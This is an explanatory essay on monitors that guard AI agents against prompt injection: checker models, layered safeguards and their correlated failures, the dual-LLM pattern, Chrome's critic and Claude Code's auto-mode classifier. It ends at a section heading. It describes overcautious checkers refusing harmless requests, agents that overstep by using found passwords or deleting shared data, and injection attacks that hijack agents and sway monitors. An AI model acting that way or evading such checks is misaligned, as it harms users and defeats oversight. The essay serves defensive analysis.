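The checker was also far too strict. It refused one reader's request for birthday ideas and, in separate sessions, the same reader's requests for *Beowulf* as a television theme song, a Cookie Monster story and an explanation of a topic in philosophy. Four requests are a very small sample, but a checker that refused 40% of harmless requests like these would refuse all four less than 3% of the time. The checker's successes are therefore less impressive, since a checker that refuses nearly everything will also stop nearly every attack. Barnes pointed out that OpenAI could have become stricter by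 changing a threshold. As far as another commenter could tell, OpenAI was already sending each prompt to a separate moderation model, so the people who broke ChatGPT's safeguards that week had apparently already got past a second check.

Oliver Habryka, commenting as habryka, thought the checker gave no more substantial guarantee than ChatGPT's existing training. Dan Foygel argued more generally that anything smart enough to detect malicious intent is also complex enough for a malicious person to fool. That may well be true, but it applies equally to human guards, and a developer can't use it to estimate how hard a checker would be to fool.

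### What later models changed

Some of these failures came from the model and prompt used in 2022. Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, tested a successor that reasons before it answers and looks for attempts to trick the model as well as dangerous requests. It judges each prompt several times and blocks it if more than a third of the judgements are "unsafe". Of 250 ordinary prompts, a checker built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked none, and one built on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, blocked one. The first checker's excessive blocking was therefore avoidable. But ordinary prompts are an easy test, and these results don't show whether a checker would let through honest writing about injections.

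In the same experiments, Armstrong and colleagues made 5,000 variants of each of 159 harmful requests by scrambling words and randomly changing letters and capitals. Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer to 26,946 of the 795,000 variants. The researchers then had the same model check 1,000 of these successful prompts, chosen at random, and it blocked 998.

So a model can recognise an attack that it would fall for if it were answering. The strictest version of the view, that whatever fools the main model will also fool a checker built on the same model, is false. But the variants were random, and the experiment kept those that worked on the main model. Nobody had adjusted them to get past the checker, and in that respect they resemble the fixed lists that Schulhoff complains about. The experiment doesn't show how often an attacker who targets both the main model and the checker would succeed. Many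 of the people Schulhoff has spoken with expect models to become more robust as they become more capable, but he is not so sure.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that all 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test failed against its newest models when auto mode, its action monitor, was on. Willison accepted that such a monitor is better than asking people to approve an agent's actions every few steps, but he wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) discussed a reported bypass of the monitor and again recommended a sandbox. Willison later agreed that the bypass was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed planted instructions.

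### A checker for the checker

In their 2022 proposal, Armstrong and Gorman suggested that a second evaluator could examine each prompt for attempts to hack the first, and that this could be done recursively. One reader tried a simple version, in which a separate session reviewed the first session's answer, and reported that it worked in some cases. But the second evaluator also reads text that the attacker can influence, so it would seem to need an evaluator of its own.

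Extra layers could still help without ending this regress. Let m₁ be the first layer's miss rate, and let m₂ be the share of the harmful prompts it missed that the second layer also misses, and so on. The share of harmful prompts that pass all n layers is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

An exact copy of the first checker, with the same prompt and the same fixed threshold, returns the same verdict, so m₂ = 1 and the copy adds nothing. If the two layers' misses are unrelated, m₂ is the second layer's ordinary miss rate. In the table, every layer has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2% when tested alone, and the system blocks a prompt if any layer flags it. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the layers' false alarms are unrelated.

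| Layers | Missed, if failures are unrelated | Missed, if each later layer misses 80% of what reaches it | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 5.9% |

Adding two layers to a single one cuts the miss rate to a hundredth if the layers' failures are unrelated. If their failures mostly coincide, the three layers still miss nearly two thirds of what one layer missed, and the operator gets almost three times as many false alarms. If some texts get past every model of the kind in use, the miss rate can't fall below the share of those texts, however many layers the operator adds.

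Long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different programmers had written separately for the same task, and found that the programs' failures were not independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites their work in asking whether checks on AI agents fail independently.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how strongly the failures of seven safeguards around one language model were correlated across the same harmful requests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of outcomes match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. As a baseline, the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model without safeguards. The two runs had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to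 get answered whichever safeguard was in place. The experiment could not show that similar safeguards share a particular weakness.

The number of layers was also a poor guide to protection. On nearly all the attack prompts, four of the seven safeguards returned the same response the model would have given without them. A single guard model cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a different kind of attack that had a thirtieth of the budget. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* notes that the closest earlier measurement, on a seven-layer stack, covered only single-turn jailbreaks and included one language-model judge. These results give little evidence of how a chain of such judges would behave when an injection addresses each of them.

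An extra layer is therefore useful only if it catches texts that the earlier layers miss. A different model might do this, or the same model with a different question, but the developer has to measure the result on attacks aimed at the whole chain. Giving the second checker only the first one's answer may not help. A bare "safe" leaves it nothing to examine, and if the first checker also gives an explanation, that explanation may repeat the attacker's claims. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that judge other models' judgements, concludes that extra layers have limited value because the models have similar biases, and that these layers mostly check internal consistency rather than truth. A checker that has accepted a false claim can still give a consistent explanation.

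The regress can end at a layer whose decision the attacker's wording cannot change. Maria's provider could use ordinary software to block invoices to any address outside her contact list. This would stop the stranger's email however many models it had fooled, provided the stranger could not get onto the list. Such software can't determine whether a letter a user asks for is fraudulent. A model or a person has to make that final judgement, with a miss rate the operator is willing to accept.

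## The view that a monitor is worth having even if it can be swayed

Many people who run monitors agree with Willison that prompt injection has no complete fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in OpenAI's web browser, calls injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it with online scams. OpenAI wants to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, using a better-trained main model, monitoring and other safeguards. David C also thinks attacks can at best be made less likely or less damaging. He trusts ordinary software that limits a system's actions more than detection of malicious text, and he warns against any product that claims to "stop" injection.

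Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for combining several protections so that one may hold when another fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests this approach for general-purpose AI and compares it with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections substantially although none is 100% effective. The comparison is a little generous, because an attacker, unlike a virus, can study a particular defence for gaps.

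### Why a second model might do better

A monitor has a narrower job than the main model because it never needs to obey anything in the text it checks, while Maria's assistant has to decide which requests in her inbox to act on. The stranger's email also has to get past both models, and wording explicit enough to make the assistant forward the invoices may look suspicious to the monitor. Changing a model's job can make a large difference by itself. When Llama 3 8B acted as a monitor, it blocked almost all the randomly altered prompts that it had answered harmfully.

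A monitor that relies on understanding prompts, rather than on a patch for each new trick, should also improve as models do, as Aligned AI hoped in 2022. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) partly supports this. Smarter models became less vulnerable to crude planted commands, but attackers then began to write emails that look like ordinary office correspondence. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests when the user made a particular request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text don't usually catch these attacks, because the task is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Greater intelligence doesn't enable a monitor to check whether a conversation mentioned in an email really took place.

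Attackers can use better models too. OpenAI trained a language model to find injections against its Atlas browser. The model could try each injection on a simulated agent and study the agent's reasoning. It wrote an email that made an agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used such attacks to train a more resistant agent, but it expects the automated attacker to improve as the underlying models do.

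Defenders of monitors add that the alternative is often no check at all, or a tired person who approves everything. Even Willison prefers Claude Code's monitor to constant requests for approval. The news site The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams, because people can learn to recognise scams while injection exploits a technical flaw in the model. But developers can train models too. A more important difference may be that every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool another.

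### Two layers and a hundred attempts

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of safeguards without saying how much protection a layer adds. The usual calculation multiplies the layers' miss rates, which can quickly make the risk look negligible. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a stack of safeguards has a one in ten billion chance of failing, if the safeguards fail independently.

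Suppose the stranger's emails hijack Maria's assistant in 5% of attempts, and in tests the monitor misses 10% of the bad outcomes (all these numbers are invented). With H for a hijack and M for a miss by the monitor, an attempt succeeds with probability

P(H and M) = P(H) × P(M | H)

If the wording that hijacks the assistant doesn't affect the monitor, P(M | H) stays at 10%, and 0.5% of attempts succeed. If it also sways the monitor, so that the monitor misses 60% of hijacks, 3% succeed. The table gives the chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

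| Attempts | No monitor | Monitor swayed by the same text | Failures independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 39% |

Against a single attempt, even the swayed monitor stops two out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed. Against 100 attempts it makes almost no difference, while the independent one still stops the attacker more than half the time. Both sides could accept every number in this table, but they disagree about how strongly the two models' failures are correlated and how many attempts the attacker gets. Real attempts are also rarely independent of each other, and an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the table shows.

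The effect of shared failures is easy to underestimate. For two safeguards that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact probability that both fail:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the monitor's 10% is its miss rate over all the stranger's attempts, including those that don't hijack the assistant, the 3% case has a correlation of about 0.38. Even this moderate correlation makes the attacker's success rate six times what it would be if the failures were independent. The increase is proportionally larger when the layers are better. Two layers that each miss 1% of attempts would jointly miss 0.01% if they were independent, but 0.39% with the same correlation.

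The invented 5% is far too high for some current models and attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time on direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker. At that rate, without any monitor, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeded. Failure rates were higher for attacks that arrived through tools and external content, as the stranger's email does.

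### Do models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. If this carries over to monitoring, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be the same across models.

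It may not carry over directly. A monitor that answers "safe" or "unsafe" can miss an attack only by answering "safe", so two monitors that both miss it always agree. The relevant measure is how often both miss the same attack.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* measured this on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a monitor should have blocked. The monitors were four general-purpose models and a set of 174 text-matching rules. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one model missed an action, the other missed it about half the time, which is not far from the invented 60%. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the models missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, about what independence predicts.

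The study converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

P_joint is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two models, ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so together they were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The figure was between 1.2 and 1.6 for every pair of models, and between 1.8 and 2.1 for the rules combined with any one model. Referring an action to a person counts as a catch in all these figures.

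Changing provider helped little. In a further test, a DeepSeek model tended to miss the same cases as the other models, about as strongly as models from a single company did. Sidot (2026), in *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, found that a false claim of prior approval could sometimes get harmful code past verifiers from three providers in an automated software pipeline.

As with the seven safeguards in the previous section, some of the overlap came from cases that were hard for every model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, this explained 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on the method. The independence of the rules also has limits. They missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of mostly cloud and infrastructure tasks they weren't written for. On another team's collection of risky code, every monitor missed most cases, and the rules paired with a model were only about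 halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody wrote any of these actions to defeat a particular monitor, so the results don't show how often one text could sway two models at once.

The same data give mixed support to the idea that newer models judge better. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. The older Sonnet 4.6 missed 4% but raised false alarms on 20%. In an earlier run, a model recorded as the same version missed 7% and raised false alarms on under 2%. The runs used different instructions or ways of presenting the actions, so the results can't be used to rank the two models. But they suggest that developers should measure both error rates again when they upgrade a monitor.

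*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a guard model that checked a main model, which is closer to Maria's case. The researchers ran the same 800 attack prompts with and without the guard, and it stopped nearly all of those that worked on the main model alone. This is encouraging, but the main model was old and had weak safety training, and the attack could only combine 30 fixed sentences with each harmful request. The guard also did worse against a second kind of attack.

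The researchers also attacked combinations of safeguards directly. Measuring six safeguards separately, excluding the guard model, suggested that 47% of attacks would get past all of them. When the attack targeted the whole combination, 57% got through, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs they attacked did better than its stronger member. Several of these safeguards hardly affected the attack, so this is a poor test of two good monitors, but it does show that a developer can add a second layer and get no extra protection.

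### The cost of false alarms

In the invented batch of 10,100 emails, 100 contained attacks, and a monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate blocked 200 of the 10,000 harmless ones. If 5% of attacks hijack the assistant, five would succeed without a monitor. A monitor that misses 10% of hijacks would prevent 4.5 of them on average, with about 44 false alarms for each one prevented. One that misses 60% would prevent two, with 100 false alarms for each. If only 0.05% of attacks succeeded, even the better monitor would raise about 4,400 false alarms for each hijack it prevented. As assistants become harder to hijack, a monitor becomes harder to justify unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

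Adding safeguards makes a system refuse more harmless prompts, sometimes by more than a developer would predict. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main model alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts chosen as counterparts to harmful ones. Separate tests of seven safeguards suggested that together they would raise this to 60%, but the combined system refused 83%. It refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused, because some safeguards changed the prompt or instructions that others then worked with. The system answered only two of another 400 harmless prompts, which were meant to test for excessive refusals. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, since both sets are unusually hard.

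Developers can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models tend to make this trade. What they flag is usually unsafe, but they often overlook harmful intent. An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make guard models for text and images reject harmless requests. A competitor who got the supplier's emails blocked this way would harm Maria's business without hijacking anything.

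### When one success is too many

An imperfect monitor is most clearly worthwhile when nobody is trying to fool it. If an agent is about to delete the wrong folder by accident, its command contains no text designed to sway the monitor, so the miss rate from ordinary tests is a reasonable guide. Spammers do try to fool filters, but a missed advertisement wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time. A monitor can also sort cases for human reviewers. If reviewers at Maria's provider can read 50 emails a day, the monitor is useful as long as the 50 it picks are more likely to be harmful than 50 picked at random. A clever attacker might still keep an email out of the queue, so the reviewers should also read some unflagged ones.

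A monitor can limit how many attempts a determined attacker gets. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give them away early. If the provider shuts out a sender as soon as the monitor catches a hijack, the stranger can succeed only if the monitor misses his first one. His chance of success is then at most P(M | H), which is 10% or 60% in the example, however many emails he was prepared to send. This limit fails if he can return under another address or practise in private on a downloaded copy of the monitor.

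Willison accepts that a central provider such as OpenAI can watch all its users for new attacks and so shorten the time each one works. This does not help the first victims. He also worries that talk of defence in depth creates a false sense of security.

How much the remaining risk matters depends on the harm one successful attack can do. Maria might tolerate an occasional bad summary, but she can't take back a month of invoices once the stranger has them, and a company may not recover from a deleted database. Even if failures are independent, a 39% chance of such a loss over 100 attempts is too high. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

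Another option is to reduce the damage from each success. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer uses software to limit refunds because some customers will mislead the worker. With a limit of £50 per attempt, 100 attempts at the 3% success rate would cost at most £150 on average (again, invented numbers). Without a limit, a single success could cost far more. The limit applies whatever the customer writes, and the monitor can still prevent some of the £50 losses.

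## The view that a monitor should not read untrusted text

A third group of designers accepts that text can sway any model that reads it, and concludes that the model making the decision should never receive the stranger's email. Maria's provider would ask whether Maria wanted a month of invoices sent to this address, instead of whether the email looks malicious. The results of Pramod and colleagues support this view, since monitors that judged the agent's action detected injections almost perfectly, while those that judged the conversation did little better than guessing.

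### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant itself in two. A privileged model takes Maria's requests and can use tools, but never reads anything a stranger could have written. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the text. If Maria asks for a summary of her latest email, the steps are:

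1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The controller does so, and the privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1.
3. The controller pastes the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as VAR2 and reports that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to Maria.

The privileged model handles only the names, so an instruction in the email cannot reach it, but the instruction can still reach the quarantined model and corrupt the summary.

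Willison makes an exception that lets the quarantined model pass on an answer if the controller can check that the answer belongs to a fixed set of categories. A monitor's one-word verdict would qualify, although the stranger's email may still have influenced it.

Willison calls his solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, it makes the assistant worse to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a corrupted summary to persuade Maria to copy private data to a website. The design also fails if someone persuades her to paste in malicious text, because the privileged model treats whatever she types as trusted.

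Hiding a value behind a name also doesn't make the value trustworthy. Suppose Maria wants a reply sent to the address given in an email. The stranger may influence which address the quarantined model extracts, and the privileged model will send the reply there without reading the address. In a note added in 2025, Willison credits CaMeL, a more developed system from Google DeepMind, with addressing flaws in his proposal.

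### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google has built a monitor partly on this pattern. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks what Chrome's browsing agent is about to do. The agent's main model reads web pages and chooses an action. The critic then receives metadata about that action and decides whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, the main model gets feedback and makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user.

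The critic receives no unfiltered web content, so Parker says it "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". He concedes that it has less context, but argues that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject. That decision may still be hard, because whether a click on "Continue" serves the user's goal can depend on the page around the button. Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contain, and they determine both how much the critic can judge and how much of a website's wording can reach it.

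Chrome also uses a similar check to decide which websites the agent may use for each task, again without reading their content. Ordinary software limits the web addresses the model composes to known public ones, because an invented address could carry private data. It also asks the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites. Unlike the critic, a separate classifier does read untrusted text. It checks every page for injections and can stop actions that result from them. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for breaching these defences, but Parker reports no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the critic.

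### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Anthropic has published far more about a similar monitor in Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent used to ask for permission before most commands, and by March 2026 users were approving 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a monitor that Anthropic calls the classifier decides instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

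Anthropic wants the classifier to stop dangerous actions whatever their cause. The agent might be overeager and use a password it found, mistake a shared resource for a test one, or be hijacked by a prompt injection. It might also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier on overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

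The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without going through the classifier. Project edits are exempt because the user can review them later. The classifier checks shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls to outside services. Its prompt is a fixed template with slots for what the customer trusts, what to block and what to exempt. By default, it has more than twenty blocking rules. For each check, the software adds the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

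The classifier's input leaves out the agent's own prose because Anthropic wants the classifier to judge the action without the agent's argument for it. An agent about to delete files may have written that the user already approved the deletion, or that the files are its own, and such a claim could persuade the classifier.

The software also leaves out tool results, such as web pages, files and the output of commands, because an attacker's text comes in through them. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs them. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website and the agent tries to do so, the classifier can block the request without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

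When Anthropic put the agent's prose and the tool results back, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to read. When it instead removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The first result supports this view because it suggests that removing text need not make a monitor less accurate. But Anthropic gives no figures for that result and describes adding both kinds of text together, so the tool results might have helped if added alone.

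The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err towards blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If it allows the action, the action runs without a second check, which keeps most checks fast. Otherwise, the second stage repeats the check with the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

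The agent still reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. An attacker who fools the probe only suppresses the warning. They must still hijack the agent and get it to propose an action that the classifier, which hasn't read the attacker's text, will approve. Anthropic says getting past both the probe and the classifier is significantly harder than getting past either alone, although how much harder depends on how often both fail on the same attack.

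### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' ordinary actions, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

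The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it can lower false alarms but never misses.

The 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 actions. To find a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate p, take the two values that satisfy

P(9 or more misses | p_low) = 0.025 and P(9 or fewer misses | p_high) = 0.025

The interval runs from about 8% to 30%, so the classifier might miss as few as one overeager action in twelve or as many as almost one in three. The synthetic leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to leaks like the ones Anthropic generated. Anthropic may have averaged several runs to get the first stage's 6.6%, since no whole number of cases out of 52 gives that figure.

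These intervals are also valid only if the cases are a random sample. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the shared history. Restoring the tool results probably wouldn't have fixed these errors, because the classifier had read the user's words and misjudged them. Anthropic later added a category of actions, including sending code or secrets externally, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user seems to have asked for them.

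### The tests of August 2026

Before changing the default, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers, recruited by a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

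The testers had no projects at risk, so they may have approved commands more readily than they would at work. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests, and the gap in the study is very large. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their reviews to the classifier's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison (2026) pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% through. Nobody wrote these commands to fool the classifier, so the study is better evidence about accidents than about attacks.

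Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

For injections, Anthropic commissioned the test by Trajectory Labs in which all 720 attempts failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the success rate:

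p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 720, the limit is about 0.4%. But Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be independent. If each scenario either always works or never does, we learn no more from ten runs than from one. Then n = 72, and the limit is about 4%. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two.

Neither limit applies to an attacker who adapts to auto mode. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models in the results. Even without auto mode, the average attack success rate against the three newer models in the results was 0.09%, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. If each model faced all 720 attempts, that rate is about two successes in 2,160.

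The same test is more informative about the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without the reviewer and 5.83% with it, so the reviewer stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it had an interest in the result. It notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

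Later that August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the bypass that Willison discussed, and Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026).

### What the monitor no longer knows

A monitor that doesn't read tool results can't check where a value came from. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel a computing job whose number the user never mentioned. The classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection from injections.

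Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send June's invoices to her accountant, and it proposes an address that she didn't type. The address may come from her contacts or from the stranger's email. If the monitor receives only her request and the proposed call, its input is the same in both cases. Let b be the share of such calls that it blocks. Across pairs like this one,

miss rate + false-alarm rate = (1 − b) + b = 1

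A better model or a different threshold can't reduce this sum. Only additional evidence can.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of this kind for coding agents in *Shall We Approve?*. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The team ran auto mode on both sets with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own classifier. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe twins. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

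If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script, because writing it was a tool call. In these tasks, however, the harmful code was already in the project. Willison has a similar worry about auto mode. He imagines a software package whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which steals data. The command looks like routine setup, and he isn't sure that any version of auto mode could stop it.

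Wu and colleagues propose running each command in an isolated copy of the workspace first. Their system, Caper, then gives the approving model a short report of what the command did, including which files it changed, which connections it attempted and whether it read any passwords. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced the share of dangerous tasks that caused damage from 62.7% to 6.9%.

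In a further experiment outside Claude Code, the team varied what the approving model read:

| The approving model reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding the conversation alone reduced the damage, but the model also blocked more of the safe twins. Adding the observed effects reduced both errors. Once the model had the effects, it did slightly better without the conversation, although the difference was only one damaged task against eight, from a single run of each version. So a monitor can read very little and still judge well if it has the right evidence. These tasks suited that approach because destroying an unrelated file is nearly always wrong. In other cases, whether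 a deletion is right depends on what the user asked for.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on cases where it was hard to judge whether an action was authorised. They wrote 128 requests, such as one to cancel an old job when jobs with similar names belonged to other people. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The miss rate rose to 81% when they included file edits, which skip the classifier. They made the cases hard on purpose, so these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

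Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to signs of a broad operation, such as a command with many targets, and doesn't check whether each target belongs to the user. To check that, it would need information about the environment that it is designed not to receive. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test a version of the classifier with that information, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since the researchers tested it in April.

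One of the changes gave the classifier more evidence. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by adding information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

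Software can collect facts like these without passing a web page or an email to the monitor. A stranger who can write to Maria usually can't change whether her repository is public, so that fact is better evidence for a monitor than an email that claims the same thing.

Some useful evidence does contain untrusted text, though. Caper's report includes excerpts that show how small text files changed. When Wu and colleagues removed the excerpts, damage rose from eight tasks (7.8%) to fourteen (13.7%), because the report then showed only that an overwritten file's size had changed. But an attacker could plant words in a file that would reach the approving model through an excerpt. The researchers told the model not to follow instructions in the report, but they didn't test such an attack. They also point out that a malicious tool could detect the isolated copy, or wait until later to do its damage.

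### Untrusted text that arrives anyway

The agent composes its tool calls after reading the stranger's email, so a call can contain the stranger's words. A message it proposes to send may quote the email, and a shell command can include text from the email in a comment. A hijacked agent could also copy a passage that the stranger wrote to influence the classifier. Anthropic removes the agent's descriptions of its calls but has to keep the part that the computer will execute, since the classifier judges that part. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent has some chance of getting past the classifier too.

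Influencing the monitor through the agent should be harder than writing to it directly, because the attacker first has to make the agent copy the passage. A developer can make it harder still by showing the monitor less of the agent's call. For example, the monitor might see only that the call would send a message with two attachments to a particular address. It would then have no text that could sway it, but it also couldn't detect a password in the body of the message.

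Untrusted text can also arrive in the user's own messages. If Maria pastes the stranger's email into her request, the monitor treats it as her own words, which is the weakness Willison saw in his privileged model. A similar problem arises when a coding agent delegates work to a second agent. The classifier that watches the second agent treats the first agent's instructions as the user's messages, so if an injection has hijacked the first agent, its instructions look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still compare the instructions with the user's request. Anthropic runs another check when the second agent returns its results, in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

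### When the text is what needs judging

All of these designs need an action that the monitor can assess separately from the text. If a user asks a chatbot for a fraudulent letter from a bank, the request and the letter are the only things to judge, so a guard model has to read them. An injection can also make Maria's assistant write a false summary without making a suspicious tool call. A monitor that checks only actions would not block the summary, even though Maria may act on it.

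Graders have the same problem. A recruiter could have a quarantined model read each CV and return only a number from 1 to 10, but an instruction hidden in the CV could still turn a 4 into a 9, which is all the candidate wants. The recruiter can add evidence that the candidate didn't write, such as the score from a supervised test, but a model or a person still has to read the CV.

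## Whether harmless text changes a monitor's verdict

Because a monitor has to read the text, even harmless text can lead it to make mistakes. Maria's honest supplier might paste a long newsletter under his question, and the newsletter might change the verdict on his email. It would influence the monitor by accident, rather than as evidence or a command. Researchers can measure this influence by adding text that has no bearing on the right answer and counting how many verdicts change.

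### Adding encyclopedia passages

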